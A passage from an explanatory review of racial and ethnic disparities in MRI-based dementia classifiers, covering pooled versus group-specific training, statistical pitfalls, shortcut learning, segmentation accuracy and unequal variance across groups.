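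The results are clearest for Hispanic participants. When each group has its own model, White and Hispanic participants have almost identical error rates, so structural scans seem to contain as much information about dementia in Hispanic patients as in White ones. The pooled model fails to use some of that information. Under pooled training, the two groups' false negative rates differ by 14 points. Training a separate model on Hispanic participants closes 8 of those points, and the rest of the gap closes only because White participants do worse with their own model.

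Training only on Black people's scans lowers the false negative rate for Black patients by less than 2 points, so a compromise between groups can't be the main reason the pooled model misses 30% of them. The Black-only model misses 28% of patients but wrongly flags only 12% of healthy people, although it was trained on equal numbers of each. If the scores follow bell curves, a lower cut-off would bring both error rates to about 19%. But if some of the missed patients have brains of ordinary size for their age, a lower cut-off would mostly add false alarms. The AUC for each group, or error rates at several cut-offs, would help distinguish these possibilities.

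White patients had the lowest false negative rate even when the model learned only from Black or only from Hispanic participants, so the composition of the training data can't explain the difference. Something about the White patients in this sample, such as more typical shrinkage or more reliable diagnoses, makes their dementia easier to recognise.

### What adding other groups changed

A model trained only on White participants missed 34.1% of Black patients and 35.7% of Hispanic patients. Pooled training that included both minority groups reduced these figures to 30.0% and 25.9%, but false alarms rose from about 11% to 14% among healthy Black participants and from about 11% to 19% among healthy Hispanic participants. Balanced accuracy therefore barely changed, rising from 77.6% to 77.9% for Black participants and from 76.8% to 77.7% for Hispanic participants.

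Models trained on a minority group had the opposite problem with White participants. The Black-only model's false positive rate differed by 20.3 percentage points between White and Black participants, and the Hispanic-only model's differed by 10.9 points between White and Hispanic participants. The rate must have been higher for White participants in both cases, given the models' other results. So the Black-only model wrongly flagged roughly a third of healthy White participants.

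That is surprising because harmonization was supposed to give healthy people in all three groups similar volumes. One likely reason is that ComBat-GAM corrects one region at a time. Two groups can have the same average and spread in every region and still differ in how the regions vary together, and boosted trees are sensitive to combinations of regions.

Ho and colleagues found similar gaps with a support vector machine and a small neural network, so the gaps aren't peculiar to XGBoost.

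### How many people each model learned from

Each run held back 170 people for testing, which left 682. If the pooled model trained on all of them, it learned from about three times as many people as a group-specific model, which had about 227. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2021), in *Embracing the Disharmony in Medical Imaging*, cite a standard bound on a model's error in which splitting a dataset into *m* equal groups makes the part due to limited data √*m* times larger, or about 1.7 times for three groups. The Hispanic-only model would then have outperformed the pooled model despite a considerable disadvantage, which makes a real difference between the groups more likely.

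The break-even formula from the invented linear example gives a rough threshold for that difference. With 144 measurements, 227 participants and two thirds of the pooled data from other groups, a separate model does better only if the squared distance between the groups' true weights exceeds about 0.95, almost four times the 0.25 in the example. Because regional volumes are correlated, a smaller distance would be enough in practice.

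If the team instead trained every model on the same number of participants, the pooled model was trained on only about 76 people from each group. Its lower accuracy for Hispanic participants would then be weaker evidence against pooling, because in practice a pooled model is trained on more data.

### How certain the differences are

A test set of 170 people contains about 28 patients from each group, so one missed patient changes a group's false negative rate by 3.5 percentage points. Ho and colleagues reduced this noise by repeating the random split 100 times and averaging. They then ran *t*-tests on the 100 results, and many p-values were below 10⁻⁸.

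These p-values are far too small. A *t*-test assumes independent results, but the 100 runs drew on the same 852 people, each of whom was in a test set about 20 times. More runs make the average more stable without adding any patients. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations comparing pairs of models built to be equally good. After 30 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, ordinary tests gave a significant difference 77% of the time instead of 5%, and the figure approached 100% with more repetitions. The paper also reports the same mistake in 204 of 210 studies examined, all from leading journals.

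One remedy they recommend, the corrected resampled *t*-test, adds the ratio of test to training participants to the usual formula:

standard error = *s* × √(1/*J* + *n*(test)/*n*(training))

Here *s* is the standard deviation across runs and *J* is the number of runs. With 100 runs, 170 test participants and 682 training participants, the corrected standard error is about five times the ordinary one. For the pooled model, the gap in false negative rates between Black and White patients is 18.5 points, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of 17.0 to 19.9 and a corrected one of 11.0 to 25.9. The Hispanic–White gap is 14.3 points, with a corrected interval of 5.2 to 23.4. The correction was designed for comparing two models, but treating the 142 patients in each group as a single test set gives similar margins of about 9 points.

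Both gaps are therefore real in this sample, although their size is uncertain. The corrected test can still be somewhat too lenient, as Zeng and colleagues found in some of their simulations. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) found that accuracy estimates in brain imaging vary more than simple binomial formulas predict.

The comparison between pooled and group-specific models is less secure because the differences are smaller. Its margin of error depends on how often the two models disagree. Assuming, for illustration, that they disagree about 15% of a group's 284 members, the margin is about 4.5 points. The Hispanic-only model's 5.8-point advantage over the pooled model is just outside that margin, while the Black-only model's 1.8-point advantage and the White-only model's 1.8-point deficit are well within it. The team also reports two balanced accuracies for the same Black-only model, 79.7%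 and 80.8%, which differ by 1.1 points.

Ho and colleagues also tested on the remaining NACC and SCAN participants and the ADNI and South Texas cohorts, but the results are inconclusive. Together these data include only 51 Black and 75 Hispanic patients with dementia. Training on everyone gave the best trade-off between balanced accuracy and gaps in false negative rates in these data, whereas training on Hispanic participants did in the balanced sample.

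Some independent support comes from the Texas cohort, HABS-HD. Baddam, AlipourPijani and Bozdag (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis on Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s Disease Using HABS‐HD Data*, trained random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) to predict the diagnosis of White, Mexican American and African American participants. Models trained on a group's own data did best, followed by models trained on the combined data and then models trained on a different group. But the abstract gives no accuracies, and the study started from 1,469 variables of many kinds, with almost a third of the values missing and estimated. The result may therefore be weak evidence about brain scans.

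### Whether the missed patients had milder disease

Scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination suggest that milder dementia, which causes less brain shrinkage, is not why the models miss more patients in some groups. Black patients scored lower than White patients, and lower scores indicate more severe dementia. Hispanic patients in the NACC and SCAN data averaged 18.3 points, almost the same as Black patients and nearly 3 points below White patients.

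Part of this difference probably reflects the test rather than the disease. Healthy Black and Hispanic participants also scored about a point lower than healthy White participants (27.9 against 29.0), and schooling and language affect scores. Allowing for that gap still leaves a difference of more than 1.5 points. But only about half of the patients have a recorded score, and those who do may not be typical.

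In the ADNI and South Texas cohorts, the three groups of patients had nearly the same average score, between 20.9 and 21.2. These cohorts would be better for comparing false negative rates at similar severity if they included more than 46 Black patients.

### Which regions drove the predictions

Ho and colleagues used TreeSHAP to find out which regions each model relied on. TreeSHAP divides the difference between a person's score and the average score among the 144 regions. A region's share is the change in the expected score when its volume becomes known, averaged over every possible order in which the volumes could be revealed. The table lists the regions that stood out in each model.

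| Region | Pooled | White only | Black only | Hispanic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entorhinal cortex | Left | Left | Both sides | Left |
| Hippocampus | Left | Right | Both sides | Right |
| Amygdala | Right | – | Right | Right |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | – | Left | – | Left |
| Middle temporal cortex | Left | Both sides | Left | – |
| Inferior temporal cortex | Left | Left | – | Left |
| Precuneus | Right | Both sides | – | Right |
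| Fusiform gyrus | Right | – | – | Both sides |
| Others | Right frontal operculum | – | Left posterior insula, right temporal pole | – |

Most of these regions are familiar from Alzheimer's research. For comparison, the team combined 168 earlier experiments, covering 4,152 participants, to map where studies most consistently find shrinkage. Agreement was strongest in the left parahippocampal gyrus, next to the hippocampus on the underside of the temporal lobe.

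The team also plotted each region's contribution to the predictions against its volume. The volumes of the right amygdala and left hippocampus affected predictions more strongly for Black participants than for White or Hispanic participants. The volume of the left parahippocampal gyrus clearly affected predictions for White and Hispanic participants but hardly affected them for Black participants.

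Models trained on different groups can produce different maps even if dementia affects the same parts of the brain in each group, because regions that shrink together can stand in for one another, as with the inputs that Gibbs and colleagues ranked. Suppose the hippocampus and amygdala always shrink together, so that a small volume in either one raises the score by 2 points and knowing the other adds nothing. A model that uses both equally gives each a credit of 1, while a model that uses only the hippocampus gives it a credit of 2 and the amygdala 0. The two models make identical predictions but produce different maps.

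In *Structural brain imaging in Alzheimer’s disease and mild cognitive impairment*, the volume of the amygdala alone separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 80%, and the hippocampus and the entorhinal area each reached 78%. The entorhinal cortex is the front part of the parahippocampal gyrus. The Black-only model already relied on the entorhinal cortex on both sides of the brain, so the parahippocampal volume may have added little.

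Studies of SHAP support this caution. *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025) reports that SHAP can drop important brain regions because their effects overlap with those of other regions. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) shows that the Shapley calculation underlying SHAP can rank a less influential input above a more influential one, and that this happens more often as inputs become more correlated. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs classifiers for which the exact calculation assigns importance to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones. These constructed cases don't show how often this error occurs with brain volumes.

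The team kept only regions whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, but if it calculated those intervals across the 100 overlapping runs, they are too narrow as well. The maps also differ between analyses. *Addressing AI Bias in MRI‐Based Dementia Classification Among Hispanic Individuals* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249 Hispanic and 2,541 White NACC participants without harmonization and reported that the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, contributed to predictions for Hispanic participants. In the later balanced sample, the only prominent region for Hispanic participants that extends into the occipital lobe is the fusiform gyrus. The adjustment method and the choice of participants both changed, and either could explain the difference.

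The 1,490 White patients are enough for ten separate sets of 142, each with its own matched healthy participants. If models trained on these ten sets gave maps that differed from one another as much as the White, Black and Hispanic maps do, the differences between the groups' maps would be no larger than chance produces. Comparing the ten models would also show how much balanced accuracy depends on which 142 White patients the researchers choose.

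## Experiments on race information in scans and in brain segmentation

Ho and colleagues found that pooling made a dementia classifier less accurate for Hispanic participants, but their maps of influential regions can't explain why, because two equally good models can rely on different regions. One possible explanation is shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Race could become a shortcut in the full NACC and SCAN sample, where 30% of White participants and 15% of Black participants have dementia. A model that could recognise Black people's scans would make fewer errors overall if it classified Black people as healthy more often, but it would then miss more Black patients.

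### Reading recorded race from a scan

A model can only do this if scans contain information about race, and they do. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025), Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network, ResNet50 and SwinTransformer, to label people as Black or White from structural scans with the skull removed. The table shows the F1 score for the label "Black".

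| Dataset | Black people in the test set | SwinTransformer | ResNet50 | Calling everyone Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 17 of 149 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| OASIS-3 | 39 of 260 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| HCP | 33 of 200 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.28 |

Each test set includes so few Black people that the differences between datasets and networks mean little, but every score is far above chance.

The networks might have predicted race from the effects of the scanner rather than from the brain, since clinics differ in both their machines and their patients. To separate the two, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, converted each scan into an image that keeps the shape of the brain but suppresses the contrast between tissues, which depends on the scanner's settings, and a list of 512 numbers describing that contrast. They trained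 race classifiers on each part and tested them on datasets not used in training.

Classifiers using the anatomical images reached a balanced accuracy of 82% to 99% across six combinations of training and test dataset. Those using the contrast numbers reached 50% to 53% in four of the combinations (chance is 50%) and 60% and 70% in the other two. A scanner quirk specific to one study wouldn't carry over to another, so most of the signal must lie in the anatomical images. Old age and dementia don't explain the signal either, because classifiers trained on HCP's healthy young adults still reached 82% and 84% in the two older cohorts.

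The separation was imperfect. A classifier could still identify which of 15 scanner and protocol types had produced an anatomical image 42.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% by guessing. Avci and colleagues also used a much smaller network for the contrast numbers, which may understate how much information those numbers contain. ADNI has only 84 Black participants, which probably explains why the anatomical classifier trained on OASIS-3 scored higher in ADNI (99%) than the one trained within ADNI (82%).

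"Anatomical" doesn't mean inborn, because schooling, medical care and the way a study recruits its volunteers can also affect the brains in a dataset.

Functional connectivity carries a weaker signal. In *ImageNomer*, Orlichenko, Daly and colleagues (2023) used logistic regression to predict recorded race in two datasets. Accuracy was 85% among 733 healthy people aged 8 to 23 in Philadelphia, and 79% among 1,165 adults in BSNIP, a study of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, accuracy fell to 68% and 66%.

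Within those averages, accuracy differed widely by race. The model trained on the Philadelphia data was right for 76% of Black and 64% of White participants in BSNIP. Its overall accuracy of 68% is barely better than the 67% it would get by calling everyone White, although its balanced accuracy of 70% is better than guessing. The model trained on BSNIP and tested on the Philadelphia data was right for 90% of White participants but only 38% of Black participants. BSNIP is two-thirds White, so the model probably learned a cut-off that favored "White". Some of the signal carried over between datasets, but not enough to classify individuals by race reliably.

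The same team also found evidence that a model used this information. A model given the Philadelphia participants' connectivity predicted their scores on a school achievement test with a typical error of 13.6 points, compared with 15.1 for guessing the average. When the team trained and tested within one racial group, the advantage disappeared. The model's error was 13.8 points for Black participants, compared with 13.9 for guessing the average, and 14.1 for White participants, compared with 14.0. Average scores differed between the groups, as did their mothers' schooling, so a model that recognised a participant's group could predict that group's average without learning anything about achievement. Splitting the sample also left each model with about half the training data, which may explain part of the lost advantage.

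### Race stays readable after adjustment

Researchers could remove the race signal by subtracting average differences between groups if it consisted only of those differences. Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024), in *To which reference class do you belong?*, tried something close to this with normative models, which work like a child's growth chart. For each of 148 regions of the brain's outer layer, a normative model predicts the thickness expected for a person's age and sex. The person's deviation score is the difference between actual and expected thickness, in standard deviations.

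Clinicians may read a strongly negative score as a sign of illness. But on a widely used chart based on about 58,000 people, many with no recorded race, Black and Asian participants had negative scores across most of the brain because the chart predicted thicker tissue than they had.

Rutherford and colleagues then built two new charts from HCP and UK Biobank, a large British health study. Only one included race as an input. They used the 148 deviation scores to predict each person's recorded race.

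| | Race left out | Race included |
|---|---|---|
| Regions where White and Black scores differ, HCP | 51% | 5% |
| Regions where White and Black scores differ, UK Biobank | 37% | 7% |
| AUC for identifying Black participants, HCP | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| AUC for identifying Black participants, UK Biobank | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| AUC for identifying Asian participants, HCP | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The adjustment removed nearly all the average differences between Black and White participants, yet a classifier could still identify Black participants. The classifier evidently used patterns across combinations of regions, which correcting one region at a time, as Ho and colleagues did, does not remove.

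Small samples may explain the increases in the last two rows. The HCP chart's correction for Asian participants comes from only about 14 people, and an average from 14 people has a random error of about 0.27 standard deviations. Every Asian participant's scores then contain the same 148 errors. A classifier can learn to recognise that pattern, so adjusting for race with too little data can make race easier to detect.

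### Whether diagnosis models use it

The fact that a network can recognise race from a scan does not prove that diagnostic models use race as a shortcut. A network trained to diagnose dementia may ignore the features that a network trained to recognise race relies on. It may also use them to improve its diagnoses, since a flexible pooled model can apply a different rule to each group only if it can tell the groups apart. Race helps as a shortcut only when it is associated with the diagnosis in the training data. In the balanced sample of Ho and colleagues, half of each group had dementia, so race did not predict diagnosis. A shortcut of this kind therefore can't be why the pooled model missed 30% of Black patients and only 11.5% of White patients.

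To test whether diagnosis models can learn the shortcut, Achara and colleagues skewed their training data. They used ADNI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and people with normal cognition. In a baseline version, the mix of race and diagnosis was about the same in the training and test sets. In the skewed version, one racial group was overrepresented among the Alzheimer's patients in the training set and the other among the healthy people, and the test set reversed this. The overall proportion of patients stayed the same. A model that had learned to associate a group with a diagnosis would do badly on the reversed test set.

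They built two skewed datasets for sex and one for race. Performance dropped markedly in the sex experiments and less in the race experiment, and it dropped more for detecting Alzheimer's disease than for recognising healthy people. The race experiment was a weaker test because ADNI had too few Black participants to create a strong skew.

Accuracy can also drop because skewing the training data leaves too few examples of some groups, such as Black patients with Alzheimer's disease, for a model to learn from. Achara and colleagues suggest this explanation for the SwinTransformer, which lost the most accuracy on Black patients and, unlike ResNet50, was not pretrained on other images.

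They therefore also checked which brain regions each network relied on. They ranked the regions by influence in the skewed diagnosis network, the baseline diagnosis network, and the network that recognised race or sex, then subtracted the baseline ranking from the other two. If skewing the data had pushed the diagnosis network toward the regions that reveal race, the two sets of differences should correlate.

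| Experiment | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, first dataset | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second dataset | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 (not significant) |

These correlations are hard to interpret because both sets of differences contain the same baseline. Subtracting one of three unrelated random rankings from the other two gives differences with an expected correlation of 0.5, so 0.32 is no evidence of a shortcut. The team ran a permutation test to allow for this, and the result for the second sex dataset was not significant in either network, despite correlations of 0.59 and 0.67. For race, the two analyses contradict each other, because the test was significant in the SwinTransformer, where the correlation was close to zero, but not in ResNet50.

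Achara and colleagues conclude that race-based shortcut learning occurs, but say that stronger evidence needs more Black participants. Their results for sex are much more convincing than those for race. Even a clear result would show only that a network can learn the shortcut from skewed data, not that models trained on ordinary data rely on it.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, accounts for the shared baseline more directly by adding partial correlations. These measure how much the diagnosis and attribute networks' rankings still agree after controlling for a balanced network's ranking. The paper's brain-scan experiment covers only sex and Alzheimer's disease, so nobody has yet used this test on race in brain scans.

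### Planting a known bias

Real scans differ between groups in many ways, and researchers don't know which differences matter. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by making 2,002 artificial brain scans. They created each one by slightly deforming the same average brain. To simulate disease in half of them, they further deformed the left insula, a region folded inside the side of the brain.

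They also assigned each simulated person to one of two groups, with the first group making up 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. In one version of the data, everyone in the first group had an extra deformation near the diseased region that marked group membership. Another version had the same simulated people without the marker, so any difference in a model's behavior between the versions must come from the marker.

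| Scans and training method | Sensitivity, first group | Sensitivity, second group | False positive rate, first group | False positive rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker, one model | 85.4% | 86.5% | 15.3% | 16.4% |
| Marker, one model | 93.9% | 73.5% | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Marker, after "unlearning" | 92.7% | 81.5% | 26.8% | 12.4% |
| Marker, reweighted training data | 84.3% | 84.7% | 14.4% | 16.3% |
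| No marker, separate models | 93.4% | 70.6% | 25.6% | 6.9% |

With the marker present, the model missed 26% of patients in the second group, up from 14%. Overall accuracy still rose from 84.8% to 87.7%, because the marker helped predict the diagnosis in these data. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have preferred the model with the shortcut.

In the unlearning experiment, Stanley and colleagues retrained the network until its internal features no longer predicted group membership better than chance, but an 11-point gap in sensitivity remained. They suggest that the marker and the disease were too alike for the network to separate them fully. When the marker was in the opposite half of the brain, the remaining gap was under 4 points. So testing whether race can be predicted from a model's internal features doesn't show whether its errors are fair.

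Reweighting gives each combination of group and diagnosis a weight that makes the two unrelated in the training data. This removed almost all of the gap. Accuracy fell to about 84%, the same as without any marker, so the model lost only the accuracy it had gained from the shortcut.

Using separate models created a 23-point gap in sensitivity even though the scans contained no marker. One model was trained on a group that was 70% sick and the other on a group that was 30% sick, and each tended to predict its group's more common diagnosis. The same effect would be expected from the invented cut-off example with 30% and 15% patients.

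The simulation used a single type of network and one simple marker, and Stanley and colleagues didn't design the groups to resemble real populations. It can show that a mechanism works, but not how often it occurs in clinics.

### Errors in the outlines of brain regions

The volumes that Ho and colleagues gave their classifier came from segmentation software, which outlines each brain region before measuring it. If that software outlines some groups' brains less accurately, those groups' volumes are less accurate before they reach the classifier.

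The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

In an early test, *A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation*, Ioannou, Chockler and colleagues (2022) trained a network called FastSurferCNN on White ADNI participants only and had it outline 78 regions in 36 White women, 36 White men, 36 Black women and 36 Black men. Most overall differences were not significant, except those involving Black women. The gaps were larger in individual regions. When the network was trained on White men, its Dice coefficient in one region that helps plan movement was 0.087 lower for Black women than for White women. No region had a significantly higher score in Black participants.

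That 0.087 difference is the largest of 78, so chance probably inflated it, and the team didn't correct for testing so many regions. They also took the reference outlines from another program rather than a human expert, so a low score might mean the reference was wrong. The team trained no version of the network on Black participants, so the experiment can't show whether including them would have helped.

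Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation*, improved on this design by using outlines that a neuroanatomist drew by hand. But their test was much narrower, covering only the nucleus accumbens, a small, deep structure, in healthy HCP participants aged 22 to 35. They compared three deep networks (nnU-Net, CoTr and UNesT) with ANTs, an older method that aligns several hand-labeled scans with the new one and combines their outlines by a weighted vote.

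They trained each network four times, each time on 30 to 33 people from a single group: White men, White women, Black men or Black women. ANTs used 10 people from one group at a time. The table shows the average Dice coefficient for the right nucleus accumbens across all 78 test participants, and the estimated gain when the training group matched the test participant's race but not their sex.

| Method | Trained on White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Gain from same-race training |
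|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.867 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.000 |
| CoTr | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.002 |
| UNesT | 0.832 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.008 |
| ANTs | 0.820 | 0.816 | 0.781 | 0.792 | 0.021 |

The choice of method mattered more than the race of the people in the training data. The worst version of nnU-Net outperformed the best version of ANTs, and nnU-Net did not benefit from same-race training. Danaee and colleagues think this is because nnU-Net varies its training images heavily, for example by rotating, stretching and blurring them, which makes it less dependent on the particular brains in its training set. Same-race training produced statistically significant gains only for ANTs and UNesT, and the gain for UNesT was barely significant.

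UNesT scored slightly higher when trained on a mixed set of 120 people, 30 from each group, than any version trained on 30 people, and its scores differed less between groups on the right side of the brain. ANTs also became more accurate with 40 mixed scans instead of 10, but the differences between groups grew in three of four comparisons (two accuracy measures on each side of the brain). White women had the lowest average accuracy, 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.18, about four times the usual spread. One completely failed outline among the 19 White women would be enough to produce that spread, so the apparent increase in unfairness may come largely from one person's scan.

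### What a biased volume does to a classifier

Some of these errors are large. When ANTs was trained on scans of Black men, its volumes for the left nucleus accumbens averaged 437 cubic millimeters, 28% below the neuroanatomist's 607. Such errors do harm mainly when they differ between groups. If everyone's volumes were too small by the same proportion, a classifier trained on them would learn a lower cut-off.

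In the hand outlines, the standard deviation of the right nucleus accumbens was about 19% of its average volume. Suppose that the hippocampus varies as much, that the disease and the true brain volumes are identical in both groups, and that the software underestimates hippocampal volume by 5% in group B but measures it correctly in group A. The error is then about 0.27 standard deviations. In the earlier cut-off example, where both groups have 77% sensitivity and specificity, this error raises group B's false positive rate from 23% to 32% and lowers its false negative rate from 23% to 15%. If the software overestimated the volume by 5% instead, the model would miss 32% of group B's patients.

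Automated outlines can also pull volume estimates toward the average. Volumes from ANTs varied only about half as much as those from hand-drawn outlines, although some of the variation in the hand-drawn outlines may be human error. This could make a patient's badly shrunken region look closer to normal.

Danaee and colleagues report that a difference in volume between Black and White participants was clear in hand-drawn outlines but not significant in 31 of 32 sets of automated ones. The difference in the hand-drawn outlines is hard to judge, because the paper puts it at about 380 cubic millimeters on the right side among men but also reports a standard deviation of 126 for all the volumes together, and both figures can't be right.

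The evidence on the hippocampus, which matters far more for dementia, doesn't yet include comparisons between racial groups. *Volume-based bias in automated measurements of lateral ventricle and hippocampal volumes* describes several studies in which FreeSurfer, a widely used program, measured the hippocampus as larger than human experts did. The difference was greatest for large hippocampi in one study of older patients, but a study of 403 adults in their forties found no such pattern. If the error depends on size, groups with different average head sizes would get different errors even from software that processes every scan the same way.

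The templates that programs use to align scans are another possible source, as Li and colleagues suspected. Rutherford and colleagues note that the template used for their own measurements came from 129 White people, 15 Asian people and one person of mixed race.

Segmentation errors also complicate the comparison of pooled and group-specific models. If the software consistently misplaces a boundary in Hispanic participants, a model trained only on them can learn to allow for the error, while a pooled model must also fit participants whose scans don't have it. Part of the Hispanic-only model's 5.8-point advantage in the balanced sample could therefore come from the software rather than from a difference in how dementia affects the brain. Ho and colleagues could check this by repeating the comparison with volumes from a second segmentation program, or by having an expert outline the hippocampus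 by hand in a few dozen people from each group.

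## Studies of what lies behind the gaps

Several factors, including inaccurate brain outlines, can differ between racial groups and make a classifier less accurate. Recorded race is also correlated with schooling, household income, movement in the scanner, blood vessel disease and the quality of a person's diagnosis. Researchers have linked some of these to prediction errors, but mostly in models that predict test scores or behavior in children and young adults. Nobody has yet shown why dementia classifiers miss dementia more often in Black and Hispanic patients.

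| Possible cause | Does it differ between racial groups? | Does it go with larger errors? | Has anyone tested this on patients' diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider variation in scans and scores | Yes, in American children, mainly in functional MRI | Yes, for behavior scores | No |
| Income, schooling and neighborhood | Yes | Yes, for test scores | No |
| Head movement | Black children's scans fail quality checks more often | Yes, for test scores and behavior | No |
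| Age, sex and clinic | Depends on the dataset | Yes | Yes, for autism, ADHD and anxiety, but not by race |
| Vascular and mixed brain disease | Yes, in a small autopsy study | Unknown | No |
| Wrong or late diagnoses | Delays differ, accuracy is uncertain | In theory | No |

### Wider variation in one group

Two groups can have the same average but differ in how widely people vary around it, a difference called heteroscedasticity. In *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 3,892 White and 844 Black children from ABCD, the study of American children that Li and colleagues also used. They call the differences "racialized" because they think these reflect unequal social conditions rather than race itself.

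The researchers ran Levene's test on every measurement from six kinds of scan. The test measures how far each child is from their own group's average and checks whether these distances are larger in one group.

| Scan | Measurements | Variance differs (p < 0.05) | Of these, greater in Black children | Still different after all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI, resting | 35,778 | 16% | 62% | 2 |
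| Functional MRI, reward task | 35,778 | 23% | 92% | 10 |
| Functional MRI, memory task | 35,778 | 12% | 69% | 0 |
| Functional MRI, stopping task | 35,778 | 16% | 85% | 1 |
| Diffusion MRI (nerve fibers) | 151 | 46% | 21% | 17 |
| Structural MRI (volumes) | 151 | 32% | 51% | 0 |

Chance alone would produce differences in about 5% of measurements, so the functional scans show two to five times as many as expected. Very few differences remain in the last column, which counts those left after the team adjusted for age, sex, family income and head motion, removed differences between study sites, cut the White group to the size of the Black group and corrected for the number of tests. Leaving out about 3,000 White children makes small differences harder to detect, so the small number left doesn't show that the variances are equal. But it does mean that most of the individual differences are small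 or have other explanations.

The structural result matters most for dementia classifiers, which usually rely on regional volumes, but it is the least stable. Without corrections, about as many volumes varied more in White children as in Black children. When Fields and colleagues corrected only for site differences, 117 of the 151 volumes varied significantly more in Black children. When they adjusted only for age, sex, income and head motion, none differed.

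Behavior showed clearer differences. Of 36 measures, 30 had significantly different variances, and 27 of these varied more among Black children. The standard deviation was typically about 12% larger, and more than 40% larger for rule-breaking and for symptoms of mania. These two measures count problems that most children don't have, and such counts usually vary more in a group with a higher average. Some of the difference in spread could therefore come from a difference in averages.

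### Why two measures of accuracy disagree

To find out what unequal variance does to a model, Fields and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, a person's outcome was half of a predictor plus random noise. They fitted one line to everybody, then repeated this with larger variances in the second group. Since the line has the right slope for both groups, the expected results for each group are

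squared error = outcome variance − 0.25 × predictor variance

correlation = 0.5 × √(predictor variance ÷ outcome variance)

The first group always has a predictor variance of 1 and an outcome variance of 3. The table applies the formulas to some of the team's settings for the second group.

| Second group | Predictor variance | Outcome variance | Squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
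| Same as the first group | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| More varied outcome | 1 | 6 | 5.75 | 0.20 |
| More varied predictor | 2 | 3 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| Both doubled | 2 | 6 | 5.50 | 0.29 |
| Predictor doubled, outcome up by half | 2 | 4.5 | 4.00 | 0.33 |

Squared error grows with the spread of the outcome, because predictions for people far from the average can easily be far off. Correlation measures how well the model ranks people, and a wider spread in the predictor makes them easier to rank. In the last row, the model has both a larger error and a higher correlation in the second group, so a researcher could report that it works worse or better there, depending on the measure.

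The same thing happened with real data. Fields and colleagues predicted the 36 behavior measures from resting connectivity and kept the 20 for which the correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.1. Squared error was higher for Black children on 18 of the 20, and the correlation was also higher for them on 15. None of the predictions was very good; the best correlation was 0.26.

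In the simulation, both groups follow the same line, so a model trained only on the second group would learn that line too and make the same errors. The simulation therefore doesn't show that pooling harms anyone. Chen and colleagues would call the extra error noise, which neither separate training nor more participants can remove. Statistical methods that allow for unequal variance can give each group an accurate margin of error without making the outcome more predictable.

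Unequal variance in the outcome also can't explain much of the gap that Li and colleagues found. They paired Black and White test participants with the same actual scores, so the two groups' scores had nearly the same spread.

For a diagnostic classifier, the variance of the brain measurements matters more. In the earlier cut-off example, sensitivity and specificity are both 77%. If a group's volumes varied 12% more among both patients and healthy people, sensitivity and specificity would each fall to 75%, a small loss. Nobody has tested whether variances differ this way in older adults with dementia.

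### People who don't fit the typical profile

*Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (Greene, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examines which people a model gets wrong. The study used functional connectivity to classify people as high or low scorers on 16 tests of memory, vocabulary, reasoning and other abilities, in a new Yale dataset that included people with psychiatric illness. The results were checked in a dataset from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and HCP, the study of healthy young adults. In the Yale data, models classified scores on 14 of the 16 tests better than chance, with an average accuracy of 68% under the best scanning conditions.

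The team repeated the training 100 times with different subsets of people. If errors were random, most people would have been misclassified about half the time. Instead, most were nearly always classified correctly, and a smaller number nearly always misclassified.

Five of 15 personal characteristics were associated with misclassification among both high and low scorers: age, race, education, general cognitive ability and head motion. High scorers with little education were often labeled low, and low scorers with a lot of education were often labeled high. Race followed the same pattern, although it was not an input to the models. High scorers from racialized groups were misclassified more often than White high scorers (the medians differed by 19 percentage points), and low scorers from racialized groups were misclassified less often than White low scorers (14 points). The association with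 race also appeared in HCP.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of the high scorers in a training set are White and 70% of the low scorers are Black. A model that relies only on a scan feature correlated with race will be right for 70% of people, and all its errors will be on Black high scorers and White low scorers. This is the shortcut described in the previous section, and a model can use features correlated with schooling or age in the same way.

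Greene and colleagues argue that misclassified people need a model of their own. A model trained only on people who had been misclassified in one dataset did well on the misclassified people in another, but worse than chance on everyone else. When the signs of its connections were reversed, it worked for the others, averaging 64% accuracy between Yale and UCLA and 76% between Yale and HCP.

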